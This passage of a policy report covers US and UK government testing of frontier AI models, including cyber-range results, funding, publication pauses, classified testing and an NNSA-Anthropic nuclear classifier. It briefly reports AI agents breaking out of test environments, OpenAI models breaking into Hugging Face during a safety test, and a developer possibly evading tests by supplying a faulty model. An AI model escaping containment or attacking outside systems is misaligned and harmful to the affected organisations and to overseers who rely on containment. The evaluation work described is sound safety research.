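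The testers acknowledged that their tests settled little, because they had limited time with the model and the version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their software to help the model recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many tests. In their full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also describe the model they tested as "a version of" o1. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on the model but left out the results.

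CAISI did not need an agreement to evaluate GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, because Z.ai published the model's weights on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded them, ran the model on its own cloud servers, and compared it with three American models and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers nine capability tests and the model's safeguards. The table below gives five of the nine scores, in percent.

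| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | – |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
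| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

The hacking and programming tests still separate these models, but the science and mathematics tests no longer do because all the models score near the top. PortBench is especially useful because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so no developer can train a model on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

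To combine many tests into one scale, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scaled its charts so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91 percent of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

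A single number per model hides uneven skills, which is presumably why CAISI calculated a separate scale for hacking. The individual scores also depend on the setup. CAISI's results on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and computing budget. When CAISI and the British institute assessed another Chinese model a few days later, they gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24 percent rather than 21.4.

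The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten longer tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI pointed out that such tests measure only how easily someone could misuse the model by typing requests. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

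This evaluation still relied on American companies' cooperation, because CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer safeguards that block requests in the public versions. With the public versions, refusals could have lowered the American scores and made the Chinese model look closer to the frontier than it was.

### Money, people and computing power

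CAISI does this work on about $10 million a year. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that the fiscal 2026 spending bill set aside that amount for the center and another $45 million for NIST's other AI research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives the same annual figure and puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The story calls the center "tiny" but doesn't say how many people work there.

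People who want very different things from the center agree that it needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year. His bill to write the center into law and authorize funding cleared the House Science Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

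The center has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, took the job in April 2026 and lost it four days later. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes him as reportedly pushed out, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. This points to a hiring problem, because the people who know most about testing frontier models often come from the companies that build them. A government that distrusts one of those companies loses some of its best candidates.

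Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. In November the center still had no permanent leader.

Despite all this, NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. The first memoranda were then 20 months old, so the center had averaged about two evaluations a month. At $10 million a year, it could have spent at most about $400,000 on each, even if it spent nothing on standards or other work. The total is also a poor measure of depth, since a quick check and a month of expert work could each count as one evaluation.

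Companies release models faster than that. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic alone introduced at least six: Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI's agreements cover five developers, so it probably has to choose which models to test thoroughly and which to check only briefly or skip.

The center's joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what a fast test involves. NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the model's release. The testers ran only a selection of hacking tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. These limited tests were enough to establish that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. In the 32-step network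 attack that the British institute had also set for Mythos, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

Computing power seems to be a smaller obstacle than staff time. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with several of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and running a finished model takes far less computation than training one. But the tests are getting longer and need more computation. In the network attack, Kimi K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion tokens in total. A test like that also needs people who can build the network and work out why an attempt failed.

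### Publication

Most of the 40 evaluations are not public. In June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on classified cyber tests, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

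NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment during the pause, on July 17, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. By November, ABC News was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. The center still issues guidance. According to NIST, the center was seeking comments in early December on a draft about how to measure the extra help AI gives people with a task.

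The evaluations that CAISI announced in 2026, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were all of Chinese models with published or promised weights. CAISI didn't need the developers' consent to test these models, so it had little to lose by criticizing them. A harsh report on an American model could make its developer less willing to share the next one. This may not be the main reason for the focus on Chinese models, because officials also worry about giving attackers useful information and want to draw attention to Chinese weaknesses. Whatever the reason, Americans can read a detailed official assessment of GLM-5.2's safeguards but nothing comparable from 2026 about the models most of them use.

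### Does voluntary access make companies candid?

The main argument for voluntary access is what companies have already handed over. A developer takes a risk when it gives officials an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and it would probably be more guarded with a regulator who could use the results to fine it or block the release. Its lawyers would want to control every exchange, and its engineers would have reason to share only what the rules required. CAISI can ask informal questions and suggest fixes while there is still time to make them.

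The companies' record is good evidence that developers will cooperate in measuring what their models can do. It is much harder to tell whether they are equally open about embarrassing problems. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but its announcement gives no example of a company that changed or delayed a model because of a test.

Critics can answer that the developer still decides when to hand over a model, in which version, and for how long. In the o1 evaluation, the testers briefly had a version that had trouble using tools, and they could not insist on a better one. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to hide anything, and unfinished software often has such faults. But a developer that wanted a low score on a hacking test could get one by giving testers brief access to a similarly faulty version, and they might not be able to tell that it was deliberate.

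CAISI's position makes it harder for the center to push back against developers. It tests the industry's products, but it is also the industry's main point of contact in the government, a role that requires good relations. It also depends on each developer for access to the next model. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), calls CAISI's work rigorous but argues that the center lacks the resources and the power to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. More money would help with staff and computing, but it would not give CAISI the right to keep a model longer.

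The threat of regulation may also partly explain why the companies cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, as California legislators prepared to vote on a broad AI safety bill, which Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted at the time. When the next three companies signed in May 2026, the White House was considering an order that would require approval before release. If such threats account for much of the cooperation, access could shrink once they fade. A supporter of voluntary testing might respond that the threat is therefore worth keeping, since it takes little effort to maintain and has so far brought in five large developers.

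Too much pressure could also do harm. SAN reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, citing national security. Whether or not CAISI's tests played any part in that case, a developer that expects its test results to lead to such an order has a reason to share less.

The same worry applies to CAISI's changing relationship with the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Some people quoted in the story hope this will bring the center more prominence and money. Others fear political staff could soften findings to please the industry. A president's staff could also be tempted to use a bad result against a company out of favor, and developers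 have no binding agreement that would prevent this.

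## Britain's AI Security Institute: testing without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI with roughly eight times the funding, and it also has no power to demand a model. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched it in November 2023 at the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce his government had set up earlier that year with £100 million.

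Sunak didn't need an act of Parliament to set up the institute. In British law the Crown can generally do what an ordinary person can do, so a minister may hire staff, rent computers and sign agreements without a statute, as long as no law forbids it and Parliament approves the money. But a minister who relies on this capacity can't order a company to hand over its software, because an ordinary person can't.

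The institute is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a separate legal body, so a later minister could have closed it about as easily as Lutnick could have closed CAISI. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. Lutnick similarly renamed the American institute less than four months later.

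### Money, staff and the intelligence agencies

The institute's budget is about $80 million a year, based on the ratio that ABC News reported in November 2026. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Some of its senior people came from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Collin Burns reportedly lost the director's job at CAISI because of a similar background.

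The institute also has priority use of public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. These computers help most with research on models whose weights are public. They are less useful for testing unreleased models, because developers usually keep those on their own servers and give testers remote access.

The institute has had links to British intelligence from the start. The head of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, sat on the original taskforce's advisory board. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, now advises the institute on its hacking tests. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, also carried out a trial with the institute of frontier models in protecting government systems, which it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

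Staff at the AI Security Institute ran a similar trial on their own research platform, spending two weeks using frontier models to search a staging copy for security flaws. According to the institute, they found and fixed several, including a previously unknown one that let an attacker impersonate other users.

### The Zero Energy test

The institute's main tool for measuring hacking ability is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described earlier. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete such a range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks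 among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had left a route through it for models to find. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the new range and that the NCSC reviewed its design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and planted no route, so a model had to find a weakness they had missed.

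The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy and published the results on December 1, 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models had no human help or internet access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes how both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

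Twelve successes in twelve runs is much stronger evidence than most of the scores in the o1 evaluation. A model that succeeded on this network only 78 percent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is probably higher. But all the runs used the same network, so they don't show how the model would do on a different one. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, is less conclusive. The institute noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

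Several conditions favored the attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection. The range also had no cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

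The institute also made a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers had intended, although it gave them no login credentials. The test therefore mostly measured what a model can do after the first break-in. The finding is still serious, because human attackers often get that far with a phishing email or an unpatched server. The next version of the range will test the break-in and what follows separately.

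The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' abilities, since a model that passes a test may be capable of more. But the results could overstate the danger to a real company, which might have a security team on duty.

The 23 successful runs used less than $7,000 of computing, if the average run cost about as much as the median one. Designing and securing the network took five months of specialist work, and the models beat it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected it to last much longer. A testing body with CAISI's budget could easily afford the runs but would struggle to keep building new ranges at that pace.

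### What the institute published

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came with a technical report. The institute published the success counts, times and costs, and disclosed that the test had no defenders and that it had made a configuration error. It also acknowledged that it could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones.

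The institute was less open about the attacks themselves. Thesis9's detailed account of the findings describes the models' research in general terms and names none of the flaws they exploited. Withholding such details is reasonable because a real company may have the same flaws, and a published solution would make the range a poor test of later models. The institute has withheld findings on whole subjects before, including its biology findings on o1.

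The NCSC published its own response the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It told organizations to take whatever they could off the internet and patch the rest within hours. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's judgment that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of basic government standards. The NCSC thought such attacks would probably be detectable, and warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. It expects models with public weights to reach similar ability during 2027.

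This seems to be the most useful result of the institute's links to the security services. The institute can measure a danger but has no authority over the companies exposed to it, and the NCSC already advises those companies.

### How the institute gets models

At Bletchley, leading developers made a non-binding agreement to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet given the institute a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to early access. Access then improved. Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, and OpenAI shared o1 in time for the joint test with the Americans.

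Companies have not always given the institute their models before release. Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025, according to Time. That August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was honoring its commitments. Nobody could take the dispute to court, because there was no legal duty to enforce.

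The Zero Energy test shows how much access a willing developer will give. OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without its cyber safeguards, and the institute tested it from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published its safety report on November 17 and rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level on its own scale. The institute's results supported that rating. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access.

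Four days of testing was enough for a model that usually won within 16 hours, but might not have been enough for a slower one. GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost two days, and a model that needed a week would have looked harmless in a four-day test. Whether OpenAI or the institute chose the dates is not public, but the institute had no legal right to the model, so it could not have insisted on more time.

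### The argument over a statute

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make the institute independent of his department. Two years later, the government had not introduced the bill.

Parliamentary committees have since pressed for legislation for different reasons. On September 14, 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill, citing discrimination, intrusions on privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", as quoted in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Such a bill would mostly cover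 how people use AI, and it could pass without giving the institute any new right to test a model.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined that question. On October 13 it took evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind how their companies work with the institute (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out five weeks later and lists ten gaps in British law. The second is the lack of statutory powers for access to models. Others include the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system and the lack of controls on how companies train models and use them internally. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so the criticism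 did not come only from the opposition.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on November 30 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted such international principles settled before a British bill. There is a case for that order, because most frontier developers are American and could delay releasing models in Britain if they disliked a British testing law. A shared standard would give them less reason to do so. But international agreements take time, and the institute will have to keep asking developers for their models in the meantime.

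### Has the lack of legal power limited its work?

The lack of a statute has not stopped the institute from measuring what leading models can do. It has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sometimes with safeguards removed, and no developer has ended the cooperation over the results it published. The institute's money and skilled staff probably explain much of this. A developer learns from a test that took specialists five months to build, and would have less reason to share a model with testers who could only run public benchmarks.

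The drawback of having no statute is clearer in the timing of tests. A test of Gemini 2.5 Pro could have informed Google's decision to release it only if it took place before people were already using the model. A fairly narrow statute could fix this by requiring developers to provide a model for testing for a set period before releasing it in Britain.

That would still leave out models that a company uses internally and never releases. The business committee pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and reached government systems. Testing a product just before launch does little about failures during the developer's own experiments. The institute would need access much earlier to cover those failures, and developers have more reason to resist early access because it would expose research they have not announced.

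Access to a model also does not give the institute authority over its release. If the institute had found something alarming in GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI wanted to ignore, it could have warned ministers and the NCSC, but it could not have delayed the launch. A law that only guaranteed access would not give it the power to do so.

A British statute would also have limited force over models held in the United States. Parliament could require Anthropic to give the institute a model, but doing so would still be illegal under American law if the US government had barred foreign access to that model, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

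## Classified testing for nuclear and cyber dangers, 2024 to 2026

The British institute's report on Zero Energy omitted the flaws that OpenAI's models exploited but published the scores. In a classified evaluation, the government can restrict the tasks, scores and pass mark to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Two presidents have told US agencies to build such tests. Biden did so in a national security memorandum in October 2024. Trump replaced that memorandum with his own in June 2026, three days after he ordered a classified cyber benchmark.

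### Why some tests are secret

Good test questions about a weapon cover the obstacles that have stopped people from building one, so that testers can see whether a model can get around them. A would-be builder who saw the questions would learn which problems to solve, and the answer key would help solve them. A hacking task based on an unpatched flaw in common software would likewise teach attackers about the flaw.

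Nuclear information is also secret by statute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls and gave the protected information a legal name, Restricted Data. Presidents can set and change the rules for most other secrets by executive order, but they cannot repeal the Act.

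Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because the Act covers it from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never seen a government document. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the theory. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* applies the theory to AI and argues that a model that pieced together bomb instructions from public sources would probably be communicating Restricted Data.

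If that is right, a model's answers could be secret even when the questions are not, and the developer's engineers would need clearances to read those answers. According to the Princeton essay, officials who suspected that a model was revealing such data could also subpoena its developer. That would be one of the few existing ways to compel a test, though a narrow one. The Energy Department's best-known work with a developer has been voluntary.

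Published tests also become less reliable over time, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text that may include the tests' questions and answers. A high score may then reflect memory rather than skill. Developers try to filter out such material, and Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on this "decontamination", but a filter can miss a paraphrase. This is a reason to keep a test private, as CAISI does with PortBench, but keeping a test private is much less burdensome than classifying it. Classification is justified only where the questions or answers could themselves do harm.

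Developers can't easily fill the gap themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, reports in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that without detailed threat information, companies struggle to identify paths to harm, design tests and decide which results should worry them. But the nuclear experts at its workshops thought much of the problem lay outside weapons design. A terrorist group mainly lacks nuclear material, so a test could check whether a model would help someone steal it or sabotage a plant. The forum wants tests of this kind that use no classified information. Such tests would help, although the weak points of real plants are often secret too.

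### How a classified evaluation runs

Agencies publish little about how they run these tests, but the main steps are fairly clear from the 2024 memorandum and from how unclassified tests are done.

1. Specialists write a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and which obstacles an AI model might remove. In the nuclear case they draw on intelligence and weapons data that no developer has.

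2. They choose a method. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and human uplift trials. An automated test can be as simple as LAB-Bench, a public set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research. In an uplift trial, people attempt tasks with and without AI. A March 2026 trial, for example, compared novices who had several frontier models with novices who had only internet search. Trials like that come closest to what officials want to know, but they are hard to run in secret, since few people cleared to see nuclear weapons data are novices.

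3. The testers write the tasks and the grading rules, and decide what score would count as dangerous. They should do this before they see any results, so that nobody can move the threshold to suit a particular model. Scale AI, a contractor with an interest in such work, describes a division of labor with CAISI in which the company builds and runs the tests while the government supplies expertise and interprets the results. A classified version would need a contractor with cleared staff.

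4. The developer brings the model to the test. Remote access won't do, because nobody may send classified questions to a developer's servers. The model therefore has to run on government computers or in a commercial cloud approved for secrets.

5. The testers run the tasks, first on the model as supplied and then, if the developer agrees, on versions with extra training or tools. A weak result from the unmodified model may only mean that the testers did not get the best out of it.

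6. Specialists grade the answers, estimate the uncertainty and judge what the score means for the threat model. They then write a classified report for officials and, where possible, a version that the developer's staff may read. Without that second version, the developer would learn that it had a problem but not what to fix.

Testers need good access to a model in a secret test as much as in an open one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. They distinguish "black-box" access, where testers see only the model's answers, from "white-box" access to its internal workings, and argue that wider access lowers the risk of missing a dangerous ability. Axios reports in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep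 up* (2026) that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that many share a single connection with a usage cap, which running a copy of the model on a government machine would remove.

### A score near the threshold

Suppose the testers have written 40 tasks and decided that a model is dangerous if it can solve at least 60 percent of tasks like them. The model solves 26 of the 40, or 65 percent, so it appears to exceed the threshold.

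But the 40 tasks are only a sample of the tasks the testers could have written. The standard error of the score is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or about 7.5 percentage points. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95 percent interval of about 50 to 78 percent. The 60 percent threshold is well inside that range, so the model has not clearly passed or missed it. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent would solve 26 or more of the 40 tasks almost a third of the time.

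The testers would need about 350 tasks, solved at the same rate, to raise the bottom of the interval to 60 percent. Writing that many original tasks could take a small group of cleared specialists a very long time. Repeating the same 40 tasks takes less work and shows how consistent the model is, but it doesn't show how the model would do on tasks the testers left out. The example is close to practice: CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on 41 tasks.

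Someone then has to decide how to treat an unclear result, which is a policy choice that statistics can't settle. A cautious agency might call a model dangerous unless the whole interval fell below 60 percent, and would flag this one. An agency more worried about burdening developers might act only if the whole interval lay above 60 percent, and would let it through. If the test were open, outsiders could see the 26 out of 40 and argue about the rule, but in a secret test, such as the cyber benchmark that Trump ordered in June 2026, even the developer might not learn how close the decision had been.

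### What classification costs

Qualified staff are probably the scarcest resource. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that federal hiring typically takes months, that pay ceilings keep salaries below those in the private sector, and that the experts with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government. The institute was writing about emergencies, but a testing office faces the same difficulty whenever it hires. Security clearances narrow the field further, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get them.

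Secure computers are also in short supply. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, moved its Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos to a classified network in 2025 and then installed OpenAI's reasoning models on it (NNSA, 2025). The laboratory wanted the models for research, but a classified evaluation needs much the same setup, so evaluators have to compete with weapons scientists for those machines.

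Testing a model inside a classified network creates risks for both the developer and the government. The developer has to trust the government with its most valuable software. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such partnerships move sensitive data across more organizations, some with weaker security. But isolation has become more attractive as a safety measure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test, Axios reported. A classified network has no route to the public internet, so a model that misbehaved there would have trouble reaching an outside company, though it might be closer to government secrets.

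The tests soon become too easy for the models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's annual AI Index that evaluations meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months". Zero Energy lasted for one round of testing. An agency that can hire only specialists with security clearances would find it harder to keep writing replacements.

Outsiders can't check the results of classified tests. The public reports on o1 and Zero Energy disclosed flaws in the tests. A classified test could contain the same kinds of error, and only a few officials could notice them. An agency could reduce this problem by giving cleared outside scientists the full record, or by publishing the number of tasks and the width of the uncertainty interval without revealing the tasks.

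### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. His 2023 executive order had called for it. The memorandum bound only federal officials and described the tests of developers' models as voluntary.

Biden divided testing by secrecy and subject. The AI Safety Institute would lead unclassified tests before release and be developers' main contact in the government. The NSA's AI Security Center would run classified tests of models' hacking ability. The Energy Department, mostly through the NNSA, would lead on nuclear and radiological risk, with both classified and unclassified tests.

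| Who | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Build the capability for rapid classified tests of help with cyberattacks | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy | Seek to build the same for nuclear and radiological risks | February 21, 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Try to test at least two frontier models before release | April 22, 2025 |
| Energy | Complete first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model | April 22, 2025 |
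| Energy, Homeland Security, AI Safety Institute | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats | May 22, 2025 |
| Energy | Set up a pilot project for those chemical and biological tests | July 21, 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute, Energy | Send the president first reports on test results | July 21, 2025 |

Biden left office on the memorandum's 88th day, a month before the earliest of these deadlines, so he had assigned nearly all the work to officials who would answer to his successor.

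The instructions anticipated ways that testing can go wrong. The Energy Department had 30 days to evaluate a model, counted from when the NNSA had it at the right classification level, so a slow transfer would not reduce the time for testing. Biden also told the department to work out how to move companies' models quickly and securely, both technically and legally. Agencies had to send their results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, so that one office could see results from all of them.

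Biden asked for a plan before any testing of AI models for chemical and biological weapons risks. He wanted safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for weapons development. This concern is specific to government testers because the United States has promised by treaty not to develop biological weapons, and other countries could see a secret program in which officials explore how someone might make one as a breach.

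Four weeks after the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute set up the TRAINS taskforce to coordinate the agencies. NIST presented it as a way to carry out the memorandum. The institute chaired it, and the first members included ten Energy Department national laboratories, among them Pacific Northwest, as PNNL (2024) announced. By May 2026, officials from more than ten agencies were taking part. The group has no power over companies and little formal structure, which probably helped it survive the change of president, since Trump could leave it alone without hurting himself politically.

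The memorandum also outlasted Biden's 2023 order by 16 months. During that time, the agencies said little publicly about which deadlines they had met.

### The Energy Department's work with Anthropic

The best public example of classified testing began in April 2024, before the memorandum, when the NNSA started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to help make nuclear weapons. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

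After a year of red-teaming, the partners began to build a tool for spotting dangerous conversations. The NNSA supplied a list of indicators that separate worrying discussions of nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that let the company's staff use it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email.

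The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, so they checked the classifier with invented examples. Anthropic used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

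Anthropic published the results in August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. It missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts but got only 3.8 percent of all prompts wrong, so harmful prompts must have made up about 73 percent of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2), leaving roughly 80 harmless ones in a set of about 300. Zero false alarms in 80 tries is encouraging but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless prompts would still make no errors on 80 of them about 9 percent of the time. In real use, almost all conversations are harmless, and a 3 percent error rate would produce 30,000 false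 alarms for every million harmless conversations.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of real conversations. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. Another system, which reviewed flagged conversations together, recognized these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that it worked well in practice but gave no accuracy figure for real conversations.

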